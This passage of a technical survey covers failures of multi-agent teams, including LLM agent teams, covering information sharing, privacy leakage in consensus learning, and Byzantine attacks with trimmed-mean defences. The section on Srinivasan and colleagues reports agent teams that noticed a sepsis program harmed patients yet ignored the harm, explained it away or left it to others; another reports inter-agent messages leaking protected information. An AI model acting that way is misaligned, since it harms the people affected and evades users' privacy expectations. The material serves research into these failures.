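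*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the idea into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

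Li and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 10 sessions per task. After discussion, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams did best, at 67.1 per cent. Most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 solved them at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with one agent's share. This selection guarantees a wide gap before discussion, but it doesn't explain why discussion failed to close it.

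On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

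GPT-4.1 failed mainly because its agents tended to agree on an option before the decisive facts had been shared. The model usually chose correctly once every fact was in the discussion. In a separate test on three tasks, an instruction to share everything raised its accuracy to only 46.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail at bringing facts out, not at reasoning about them. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this conclusion less well. Adding a secretary, which can only repeat what the agents have already disclosed, raised accuracy from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent. Either the agents had been overlooking facts already in the discussion, or the summaries prompted them to disclose more.

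### Messages that lose facts, and readers that misuse them

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separated these causes by using problems whose answers can be calculated exactly. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If the two are independent and each type is equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50 per cent. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types.

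In a fuller version of this task, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 answers right, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60. The loss came from the message format, so reading the messages more skillfully could not have recovered it.

An agent can also fail to use information it has received. In one test, an agent had to look up an entry in another agent's table of 1,024 yes-or-no decisions. A compact message delivered the whole table, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when its reasoning limit was raised eightfold, so it had needed more computation to use the table. In a smaller lookup task, a Gemma model failed in 32 of 50 cases to send the question to the agent with the table, so that agent didn't know which entry to send.

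*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built team decisions from 12 collections of real legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each decision, it identified a set of facts that were sufficient together and individually necessary. Averaged over eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were split among a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the source documents.

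In the financial tasks, teams missed facts because the coordinator asked narrow questions that could draw out only part of what an agent knew. When one agent held nearly all the important facts, 99.2 per cent of the agents whose facts the team needed still spoke, but a team could hear from all of them and still lack decisive evidence.

In a set of tax problems, the final decision-maker received the necessary evidence but often failed to use it. Some agents had source documents but no relevant facts, and they also sent messages. With all messages included, the team succeeded in 21.2 per cent of cases. When Park and colleagues deleted only those agents' messages and asked for a new decision, the success rate rose to 68.9 per cent. The messages containing the necessary facts were the same in both conditions. The test doesn't show whether the extra messages were misleading or merely too long.

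Other benchmarks also distinguish sharing information from using it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports that agents often find a suitable way to communicate but still fail to reach a correct joint answer. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) identifies disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. It cites a similar result in human groups, where a language-model facilitator increased sharing but did not improve the final decision.

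### Training language models as a team

Developers usually train language models individually, so one remedy is to train them together. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models the collaboration as a Dec-POMDP. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent's observation in this model is its prompt, its action is a complete response, and the horizon is the limit on the number of turns. All agents share one reward, and each keeps its own record of the dialogue.

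The MAGRPO algorithm has the team attempt the same task several times. At each turn, it compares the return from that point on with the average across the attempts. If four attempts earn 1, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 2. Every agent then makes its responses in the second attempt more likely and its responses in the first less likely. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes this signal as shared by all participating agents.

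The update is a form of the decentralised policy gradient that independent learners use, so it can lead to the same local optima as in the matching game. In tests on writing and coding, the trained teams produced high-quality responses efficiently. In a follow-up, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) added beliefs about the context. This improved on simple actor-critic methods in Minecraft, web searches and tool use, especially in tasks with several turns.

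Better communication does not guarantee better decisions. Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and its team on contract problems, rewarding only the final decision. On 36 validation problems, the coordinator questioned every member 100 per cent of the time after training, up from 80.6 per cent, and the decision score rose from 12.0 to 22.4 per cent. On 26 problems about merger agreements, which the team had not trained on, every member contributed in all 26, up from 20, but the decision score barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent.

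Transfer was better in a second experiment, where a policy trained partly on financial problems for two or three agents raised the score of four-agent teams from 25.5 to 40.8 per cent on new problems of the same type.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also have access to the information it needs and fail to act on it because each member leaves the problem to someone else, which is called diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in cooperative teams that had no hostile members and whose agents all ran on the same Claude model.

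One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to detect at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program therefore had to detect at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

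Either a single agent built the whole program or a manager divided the work among eight coders. The coders could not message one another, but they and the manager could all read the same files and run the program. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability, or its team's result on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how its teams will do on another.

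To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model label each transcript for whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to others.

In a regression over all five models, single agents had an average advantage of 24.1 points in detecting sepsis. The advantage fell to 18.4 points after accounting for testing, to 16.8 after also accounting for whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 3.9 after adding attempts to fix it. Most of the drop came at the last step, so the teams' main weakness seems to have been a failure to act on known harm, although the size of each drop partly depends on the order in which the behaviours were added.

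Such a regression cannot prove cause and effect. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every positive label with a quotation. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

Experiments with different team designs provide more direct evidence. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to check safety. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more often. The most reliable design combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It brought teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task, but in the news task, teams of Opus 4.6 agents still scored 8 points below a single agent.

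The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it raised detection by about 15 points, apparently by making the coders' decisions more cautious. A safety lead addresses the lack of ownership directly, because one agent is assigned to check the whole system and has the authority to repair it.

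## What agents reveal when they share only summaries

Partial observability makes coordination harder, but it can seem to help privacy. Zhang and Zavlanos give privacy as one reason not to share states and actions. If the sixteen warehouses belonged to competing firms, would withholding this information be enough to protect them?

Whether sharing only summaries protects a firm depends on what the firm wants to hide: its stock and demand, its shipments, its rewards, its shipping rule, or its training data, which is the record of all these over time.

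What a summary reveals also depends on who observes it. A neighbour sees the messages it receives, and several colluding neighbours can pool theirs. An eavesdropper may intercept messages on every link. A central server, if the team has one, receives reports from every agent. Most work on this problem assumes "honest but curious" observers, which follow the protocol but try to infer more than they should.

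### Reading returns from averaging messages

In the zeroth-order algorithm without value tracking, the first number an agent sends in each episode is its return, so its neighbours learn that return exactly. In the warehouse problem, a return of 0 means the warehouse never ran short during the episode, and a large negative return means serious shortages. The return does not show when a shortage occurred or how much the warehouse shipped.

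Further rounds of averaging reveal more. In the chain of three agents with returns of 9, 3 and 0, agent 1 receives a 3 from agent 2 in the first round and a 4 in the second. If agent 1 knows the averaging weights, it knows that the 4 is a third of the sum of all three returns. It can then calculate agent 3's return as 3 × 4 − 9 − 3 = 0, although agent 3 never sent it a message. In a longer chain, each extra round reveals one more return, so the warehouse at one end can recover the returns of all fifteen others after fifteen rounds. In a branching network, a message can mix several unknown returns, and the observer may learn only a weighted sum of them.

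With value tracking, agents still send their raw returns in the first episode. After that, they send their last estimate plus the change in their return. In the earlier example with one round per episode, agent 3 has an estimate of 1 when its return rises by 3, so it sends 4. Agent 2, its only neighbour, has both numbers that agent 3 averaged to get the 1, so it can subtract 1 from 4 to find that agent 3's return rose by 3.

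Agent 1 cannot do the same to agent 2, because agent 2's last estimate includes agent 3's return, which agent 1 has not seen. But with two rounds per episode, agent 1 can calculate agent 3's return as above and then recover both of the others' returns in every episode.

| Observer, with one round per episode | Without value tracking | With value tracking |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | The agent's return in every episode | Its first return, and later ones if the neighbour also knows every message the agent receives |
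| All the agent's neighbours, colluding | The agent's return in every episode | The agent's return in every episode |
| An eavesdropper on every link | Every agent's return in every episode | Every agent's return in every episode |

### Averaged critics and noisy rewards

In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 consensus actor-critic, the messages agents exchange can reveal an individual agent's reward function, even though the final averaged model of the team's mean reward cannot. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method does not harm privacy because agents never transmit their rewards directly and no one agent's reward function can be recovered from the averaged model.

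After each step, agent i adds β eᵢ φ(s, a) to its critic's parameters and sends out the updated parameters. The prediction error eᵢ contains the agent's reward. An observer that knows every message into and out of agent i can calculate the parameters before the update and use the difference to find eᵢ. Earlier messages give it every other term in eᵢ, so it can solve for the reward. Since every agent in this method sees the global state and the joint action, a curious neighbour that knows all these messages could reconstruct the reward function one state and joint action at a time.

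Sending sensitive values to fewer agents limits who sees them, but the recipients still see them in full. In *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies*, for example, agents send their true policy parameters only to direct neighbours, who therefore see the exact policies.

Agents can also add noise to their rewards before sharing them. In *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) have each agent multiply its reward by 1 + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the agent chooses. This method has no formal privacy guarantee, and it leaves a reward of zero unchanged. If a warehouse's reward were zero whenever it had stock, its neighbours would know exactly when that was, and the noise would hide only the size of its shortages.

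A curious neighbour can estimate even the size of a reward if similar situations recur. With σ = 0.5, a single report of a reward of −16 has a standard deviation of 8, but the average of 100 such reports has a standard deviation of 0.8. Chen and colleagues recommend large batches of samples so that the noise averages out for the learner, but a neighbour can average it out in the same way. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* adopts the method and notes that more noise strengthens privacy but makes the estimate of the team's reward more variable.

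### Why a private average cannot be exact

Differential privacy limits what any observer can infer, whatever else it knows. Let x and x′ be two lists of the agents' values that are identical except that one agent's value differs by at most Δ. An averaging method is ε-differentially private if, for every set M of possible message records,

P(M | x) ≤ e^ε · P(M | x′)

A small ε means the messages would have been almost as likely if the agent's value had been different. With ε = 0.1, no set of messages can be more than 1.11 times as likely under one value as under the other. With ε = 3, the limit is about 20 times.

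Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés (2015), in *Differentially Private Average Consensus*, proved that no such method can also guarantee that the agents reach the exact average. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the method is private and always reaches the exact average of n values.
2. Raise one agent's value by Δ. The correct average rises by Δ/n.
3. The other agents' starting values have not changed, so the messages alone determine where those agents end up.
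4. Consider the message records that bring them close to the old average. With the old values, such a record is almost certain to occur. With the new values, it is almost impossible.
5. Privacy requires the first probability to be at most e^ε times the second. That fails for any finite ε, because the second probability can be made as small as we like.

The result applies even to convergence in distribution, the weakest standard form of convergence. A private method can at best be right on average, with as little scatter as possible.

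For a single average, the most accurate version of the algorithm that Tallapragada and colleagues studied is also the simplest. Each agent adds noise to its value once, before the first message, and the agents then average as usual. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero, with scale Δ/ε. If all n agents use the same ε, the variance of the result is 2Δ²/(nε²). For Δ = 1, the standard deviation of the error in the average is:

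| Privacy loss ε | Three agents | Sixteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.16 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In the chain with returns of 9, 3 and 0, the true mean is 4, so an error of 8.16 would make the estimate useless. A larger team gets a more accurate average at the same level of privacy because the agents' noise partly cancels out.

Policy learning is harder than computing one average because it depends on small differences between noisy numbers. Suppose the sixteen warehouses use Δ = 1 and ε = 1 and average completely in every episode. The change between two successive estimates then has a noise of 0.5. With δ = 0.1, the zeroth-order update turns this into a noise of 5 in the estimated slope for a perturbation entry of 1.

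This level of noise protects one return in one episode. A lasting secret, such as a seasonal pattern in demand, affects every return, so each message gives the observer more information about it. *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Ono and Takahashi, 2020) states that privacy losses add up over successive releases. To keep the total loss at 1 over 1,000 episodes, the loss per episode could be at most 0.001, and the noise in the sixteen-agent average would rise from 0.35 to 354. Simple addition overestimates the loss, and tighter accounting methods need less noise, but the noise required still grows with the length of training.

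### Masks that cancel and secure sums

Some methods keep the average exact but provide a weaker privacy guarantee. In one family that Tallapragada and colleagues describe, each agent adds noise that sums to zero over several successive messages. The noise disturbs the early rounds, but the agents still converge to the true average.

Agent 1, for example, could hide its return of 9 by adding 5 and sending 14. After averaging with agent 2's 3, it would hold 2/3 × 14 + 1/3 × 3 = 10.33. It would then subtract 5 and send 5.33. An eavesdropper that heard only agent 1's messages could not tell how much of the drop from 14 to 5.33 came from the mask. But agent 2 knows both numbers that agent 1 averaged, so it can calculate 10.33 and infer from the 5.33 it receives that the second mask was −5. If it also knows that there are only two masks, it can infer that the first was +5 and the return was 9.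 Such masks protect an agent only if no observer hears both its messages and those of all its neighbours.

Secure summation hides the individual values by splitting them. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2023), in *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a scheme called additive secret sharing. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 101, the three agents could proceed as follows:

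1. Each agent splits its value into three shares that add up to it. All but one are random, and the last makes the total right. Agent 1 splits 9 into 40, 85 and 86, which add up to 211, or 9 after wrapping around twice. Agent 2 splits 3 into 17, 60 and 27, and agent 3 splits 0 into 72, 5 and 24.
2. Each agent keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each agent adds up the shares it now holds, which gives 28, 49 and 36, and announces the result.
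4. The announced numbers add up to 113, or 12 after wrapping around. The mean is 12/3 = 4.

Each share on its own is a random number, so agent 2 learns nothing from the 85 it receives. The sum is exact apart from rounding, because the agents must first convert decimals to whole numbers. The method needs a private channel between every pair of agents, but the sixteen warehouses' communication chain directly links only 15 of their 120 pairs. The warehouses would also send 240 shares for each sum.

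No protocol can hide what can be inferred from the exact result. If agents 1 and 3 collude, they can subtract their own returns, 9 and 0, from the total of 12 and learn that agent 2's return was 3. Differential privacy still protects an agent however many others collude, because each agent adds noise before sharing anything.

### Two designs for team learning

Gohari and colleagues combined secure summation with differential privacy in a private version of VDN, whose ordinary training collects every agent's histories and actions in one place. In the private version, called PE-VDN, each agent keeps its own data and its own part Qᵢ of the team's value, and calculates a single number for each stored step:

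mᵢ = γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

The team's prediction error is the shared reward plus the sum of all the mᵢ. The agents compute this sum with secret sharing, and each agent then multiplies the error by the gradient of its own Qᵢ. This gives exactly the update that the central trainer would make.

A trained policy can still reveal information about its training data. Ono and Takahashi give the example of a robot cleaner whose policy lets an attacker estimate the layout of the room where it was trained. PE-VDN therefore also uses DP-SGD, a technique that limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it.

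Gohari and colleagues tested the design on a StarCraft map where three agents fight three enemies. Keeping the data local and adding secure summation hardly changed the win rate. When noise was also added, the team achieved 80 per cent of ordinary VDN's win rate at ε = 2.90. At this ε, changing one record in the training data can make an outcome up to 18 times as likely, with a further allowance of about 0.0005 in probability for outcomes that exceed this limit. The noisy policy's win rate fluctuated so much during training that the method saved the policy's best versions and penalised the agents for moving far from them. Results from a single small map are weak evidence of how much the win rate would fall for larger teams.

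In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2024), agents share only preferences. A server selects pairs of time periods and asks every agent which period was better for it. Each agent checks its own rewards and answers "the first", "the second" or "about equal". Each agent uses its teammates' answers to train a model that predicts their reward from its own observations and actions. It then maximises its own reward plus the predicted reward.

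To hide its true preferences, an agent gives a random answer with probability ζ. Since a random answer is sometimes the true one, the agent answers truthfully with probability 1 − 2ζ/3 and gives each of the other two answers with probability ζ/3. The ratio of these probabilities gives a privacy loss of ε = ln((3 − 2ζ)/ζ) for each ranking:

| Chance of a random answer ζ | Chance of the true answer | ε per ranking |
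|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 0.56 |

In one test, two agents in separate rooms could pull levers that dropped either a coin or a bomb in the other's room. Independent learners earned little because neither agent could see the effect of its choice. Agents that shared rankings earned far more, even with noise at ζ = 0.8, though slightly less than without noise. In a foraging task where two agents had to lift each item together, agents that shared rankings collected nearly all the food, matching agents that shared all observations and actions. Each result comes from only three runs.

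The guarantee covers a single ranking and assumes that no agent sees any part of what another sees. Ahmed and Ghasemi warn that if agents' views overlap, an observer could deduce rewards from repeated rankings of similar situations. By the addition rule, the total ε for twenty rankings at ζ = 0.4 could reach 34, which is no meaningful protection. The server must distribute the questions and collect the answers, but agents do not have to trust it with their true preferences, because they randomise their answers before sending them.

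Agents can also train privately without a server. *Generalizing Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Multi-Agent Consensus* (Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok, 2023) addresses attacks in which a neighbour inspects shared parameters to find out whether a particular record was in an agent's training data. Each agent adds noise to its gradients before updating and sharing its parameters. Under the paper's assumptions, the agents still converge, but only to within an error proportional to the noise. The experiments cover classification rather than policy learning, and the paper leaves colluding attackers to later work.

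### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory quantifies how privacy affects a single learner. The algorithm in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) updates its policy only once per batch of episodes, which limits how often it releases information. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows as K^(3/5) over K episodes. Halving the average loss per episode therefore takes about 5.7 times as many episodes, compared with four times for the √K rate common without privacy. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) finds that a private policy can perform well if the designer balances the noise against the size of each policy update. Neither result covers a team whose members must exchange messages.

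In wireless teams, the channel adds noise to messages. *Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy in Distributed Cooperative Control?* (2026) describes the resulting privacy as free because agents do not have to add noise of their own. *To What Extent Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy* (Ma, Spurgeon and colleagues, 2026) examines the idea with a more realistic model of moving vehicles that hold a formation. The secret is the relative weight each vehicle gives to accuracy and saving effort, and an eavesdropper can intercept messages anywhere along the links.

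Ma and colleagues prove that the total privacy loss can stay bounded over unlimited time. But the formation error settles at a random value that need not be zero, so privacy still reduces accuracy. Designers also cannot tune this noise. Part of it grows with the distance between sender and receiver, so an eavesdropper close to the sender would avoid most of that part. *Differentially-Private Decentralized Learning in Heterogeneous Multicast Networks* (Ziaeddini, Yakimenka and Kliewer, 2025) lets agents adjust both their added noise and their transmission power to meet privacy and energy budgets, but for training a shared model, not for control.

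Teams of language models leak information in similar ways, because their internal messages often contain more than their final answer. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) found that inter-agent messages and shared memory leaked protected information at 2.1 times the rate of the final output. Checking only the output missed 41.7 per cent of violations, while blanket redaction lowered task success by 30 to 65 percentage points. *LCGuard* (2026) points out that an observer can combine traces from several links to recover information too weak to read on one, much as colluding neighbours can combine averages.

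Summaries can also leak private information. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that arranges a meeting and knows why a person is unavailable. Removing the word "medical" from its message may not hide the reason if the pattern of absences suggests it. Their protocol sends only what the receiver needs, such as one feasible time, and attaches rules on forwarding, storage and expiry that the surrounding software enforces. In their tests, a filter that released the same short text without these rules gave similar protection at first, but allowed the text to be forwarded and stored later.

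### How privacy noise hides faults

If observers cannot tell whether a warehouse's return was 3 or 4, they also cannot tell whether a faulty sensor reported 4 instead of 3. Differential privacy limits how well any test of the messages can detect such errors. Suppose a test raises a false alarm for a fraction p of honest reports. If an agent's value is wrong by Δ and the agent adds the usual noise, the test detects the error with a probability of at most e^ε · p. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this limit is 13.6 per cent at ε = 1 and 5.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, where even the best possible test is hardly better than raising alarms at random.

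Larger errors are easier to detect, because an error of ten times Δ raises the limit to e^(10ε) · p. Persistent errors are also easier to detect, because noise averages out over many reports. But an observer can average out the noise on honest reports in the same way, so a team that keeps its long-run privacy loss small also limits its ability to find persistent errors.

Secure summation hides individual faults even more completely. If agent 1 enters 39 instead of 9, the announced total is 42 and the mean is 14 instead of 4. The others may notice that the mean looks wrong, but they can't trace the error to agent 1 from the shares they received, because shares look random whether or not the original value was correct. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022) addresses privacy and false messages together, but for bandit problems, in which agents repeatedly choose among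 options and their choices do not change a shared state.

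## Faulty and hostile agents, and attacks that need no inside knowledge

Even without privacy noise, an agent that cannot see the others' rewards has little to check their messages against. If warehouse B reports a return of 0, B may never have run short, its stock sensor may be broken, or its owner may be lying. Warehouse A sees only its own stock and demand, so it cannot tell which. It can reject impossible values, such as a positive return, but a false report of 0 always looks plausible.

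A Byzantine agent is a team member that may depart from the protocol in any way. The term covers both faults and malice, since a stuck sensor and a deliberate lie can produce the same messages.

### One agent that does not average

In the chain of three agents with returns of 9, 3 and 0, suppose agent 1 sends 9 in every round and ignores the replies. A software fault could cause this as easily as a hostile owner. The other two agents follow the protocol, with the same weights as before:

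| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.22 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 7.54 | 6.64 |
| 30 | 9 | 8.90 | 8.85 |

The true mean is 4, but agents 2 and 3 drift towards 9. After one round they hold the same numbers as if agent 1 were honest, so the problem can't be detected from the first messages. Extra rounds normally make the estimates more accurate, but here they eventually make them worse. The agents also agree more and more closely, so a check for agreement would not reveal the problem.

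In the zeroth-order method, if agent 1 sends 9 in every episode and the averaging runs to completion, the other agents stop learning because their estimates never change. If it sends its own current return each time, the others learn mainly to increase that return. After ten rounds, agent 1's return has a weight of 81 per cent in agent 2's estimate and 70 per cent in agent 3's, instead of about a third in each.

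With value tracking, a single false message can have a lasting effect. If a bad link adds 6 to one message in the chain, the receiver's estimate rises by 2, and the average of the three estimates rises by 2/3. Later episodes start from these inflated estimates, so the average stays too high.

### How one agent can redirect a whole team

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that the consensus actor-critic of 2018 has the same weakness. They studied the version in which agents average a critic of the state's value and a model of the team's mean reward. One agent, the adversary, trains both on its own rewards, which it may have altered to suit its purpose. It sends its parameters to its neighbours but does not average in theirs. The proof has four steps:

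1. The adversary's parameters do not depend on anyone else's messages. While the policies stay fixed, these parameters settle where a lone learner with the adversary's rewards would settle.
2. Averaging pulls all the agents' parameters together. The honest agents' own rewards pull them apart again, but the learning steps shrink over time and the averaging weights do not, so the disagreement vanishes.
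3. The adversary never moves towards the others, so the agents can only end up agreeing on its parameters.
4. The policies learn more slowly than the critics. Every agent therefore ends up improving its policy according to a critic of the adversary's return.

The honest agents' policies converge to a stationary point of the adversary's objective, as the critics estimate it. How good this point is for the adversary depends on how well the linear critics fit. The theorem covers only the case of a single adversary that sends the same message to all its neighbours, but this narrow attack is enough to show that the algorithm is fragile.

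In this model, every agent sees the global state and all the actions, so the weakness comes only from private rewards. If all the agents received the same reward, each could train a critic on its own data without relying on its neighbours' critics.

In the test, five agents moved around a six-by-six grid for 200 episodes. Each could exchange messages with all the others, and lost reward for collisions and for its distance from its own target. All five reached their targets when none was an adversary, but when one was, only the adversary reached its target. The adversary's reward depended on the others only through collisions, so agents serving its objective had no reason to go to their own targets. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. Figura and colleagues do not report how often the attack succeeded over repeated runs, so the test only illustrates the theorem.

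### Trimmed averages

The most common defence is for agents to discard extreme values before averaging. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines the f-trimmed mean, where f is the largest number of Byzantine agents the team wants to tolerate. An agent sorts the values, removes the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest.

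Suppose five agents can all message one another. Four are honest and hold 2, 3, 4 and 7, with a mean of 4. With f = 1, the result depends on the fifth agent as follows:

| Fifth agent sends | Ordinary mean | Values kept | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.2 | 3, 4, 7 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| −100 | −16.8 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

Whatever the fifth agent sends, the trimmed mean stays between 3 and 4.67.

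Trimming also removes honest values. If four warehouses have returns of 0 and a fifth has a return of −40 because it keeps running short, the true mean is −8 but the trimmed mean is 0. The team's estimate leaves out the warehouse that most needs stock, so its neighbours get no credit for helping it.

Trimming can also fail when agents exchange several parameters at once. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and each receives 4 less in state 1. They estimate the mean reward with two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A Byzantine agent always sends a level of 5 and a slope of −10. Trimming removes both false numbers, but it also removes the lowest honest level and the highest honest slope. The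 errors this causes in the two parameters partly cancel in state 1 but not in state 0, where the estimate is above 3, the highest honest reward.

To fix this, they trim prediction errors instead of parameters. All agents see the same state and use the same features, so an agent can estimate a neighbour's prediction error from the neighbour's new parameters. It then discards up to H errors above its own and up to H below, averages the rest, and updates its critic with the result. However many parameters a Byzantine agent sends, it can influence this step only through the one error estimated from them.

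Tests on a six-by-six grid used a team of five agents. In three scenarios, one agent was either greedy and ignored the others' messages, faulty and always sent the same parameters, or malicious and tried to lower the others' returns. In all three, the honest agents did poorly without trimming but learned near-optimal policies with it (H = 1). When all five agents were honest, trimming made almost no difference. These results are averages over five runs.

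### How many links trimming needs

Trimming works only if agents have enough neighbours. An agent at the end of a chain has only one neighbour. With H = 1, it would discard that neighbour's value whenever the two agents' values differed, so it would learn nothing from the team.

The usual condition is (2H+1)-robustness, where H is the largest number of Byzantine agents among any honest agent's neighbours. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. With H = 1, the network must be 3-robust. Five agents that can all message one another meet this condition. The warehouses don't meet it in either the chain or the grid. In the grid, for example, two corner warehouses can each be treated as a group of one, and neither has the three outside neighbours required.

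Lee and Panagou (2026) note in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that checking the condition is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does this quickly for every large network. With sixteen agents, a computer can check all of the roughly 21 million pairs of groups one by one, but each additional agent roughly triples that number.

### Why trimming usually leaves an error

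Figura, Lin and colleagues prove that the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of their own mean return. The theorem requires a (2H+1)-robust network and Byzantine agents whose policies eventually stop changing.

Trimming leaves an error for two reasons. A false value within the honest range can survive, as the 5 did in the example above. Trimming also makes the exchange one-sided, because agent A may keep B's value while B discards A's. Some honest rewards then count for more than others, and the averaging no longer preserves the mean.

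The neighbourhood grows as the honest agents' rewards differ more. If all honest agents have identical rewards, it shrinks to a single point, and false messages can no longer affect where the critics settle. The warehouses' rewards are far from identical, since one warehouse may run short while another is full.

Filtering messages also doesn't stop agents from taking harmful actions. A hostile warehouse could refuse to ship stock while reporting its return truthfully. Figura, Lin and colleagues therefore aim for the best policy in an environment that the Byzantine agents still influence. That environment may be much worse than one without them.

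### Why no algorithm can recover the honest average

A better filter could not remove this error in every case. Hairi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always learn the value of the honest agents' average reward if one agent may be Byzantine. The result holds even when every agent can message every other, all agents see the global state, the policies are fixed and the rewards are not random.

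For example, suppose four agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If agent 1 is Byzantine but follows the protocol perfectly, the honest agents' average reward is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. If agent 4 is Byzantine instead and does the same, the average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same conclusion, which is wrong in at least one case.

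An agent that invents a reward but follows every other rule of the protocol can still be called Byzantine. Its messages look exactly like those of an honest agent that really receives that reward, so no analysis of the messages can distinguish the two.

Hairi and colleagues then set a weaker goal, optimizing some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. They prove that an algorithm that must tolerate up to f Byzantine agents can guarantee a positive weight to at most h − f of the h honest agents' rewards. If sixteen warehouses want to tolerate three Byzantine members and three really are Byzantine, at most ten of the thirteen honest rewards can be guaranteed to count. If all sixteen are honest, the limit is thirteen, so three rewards have no guarantee even though no member is Byzantine.

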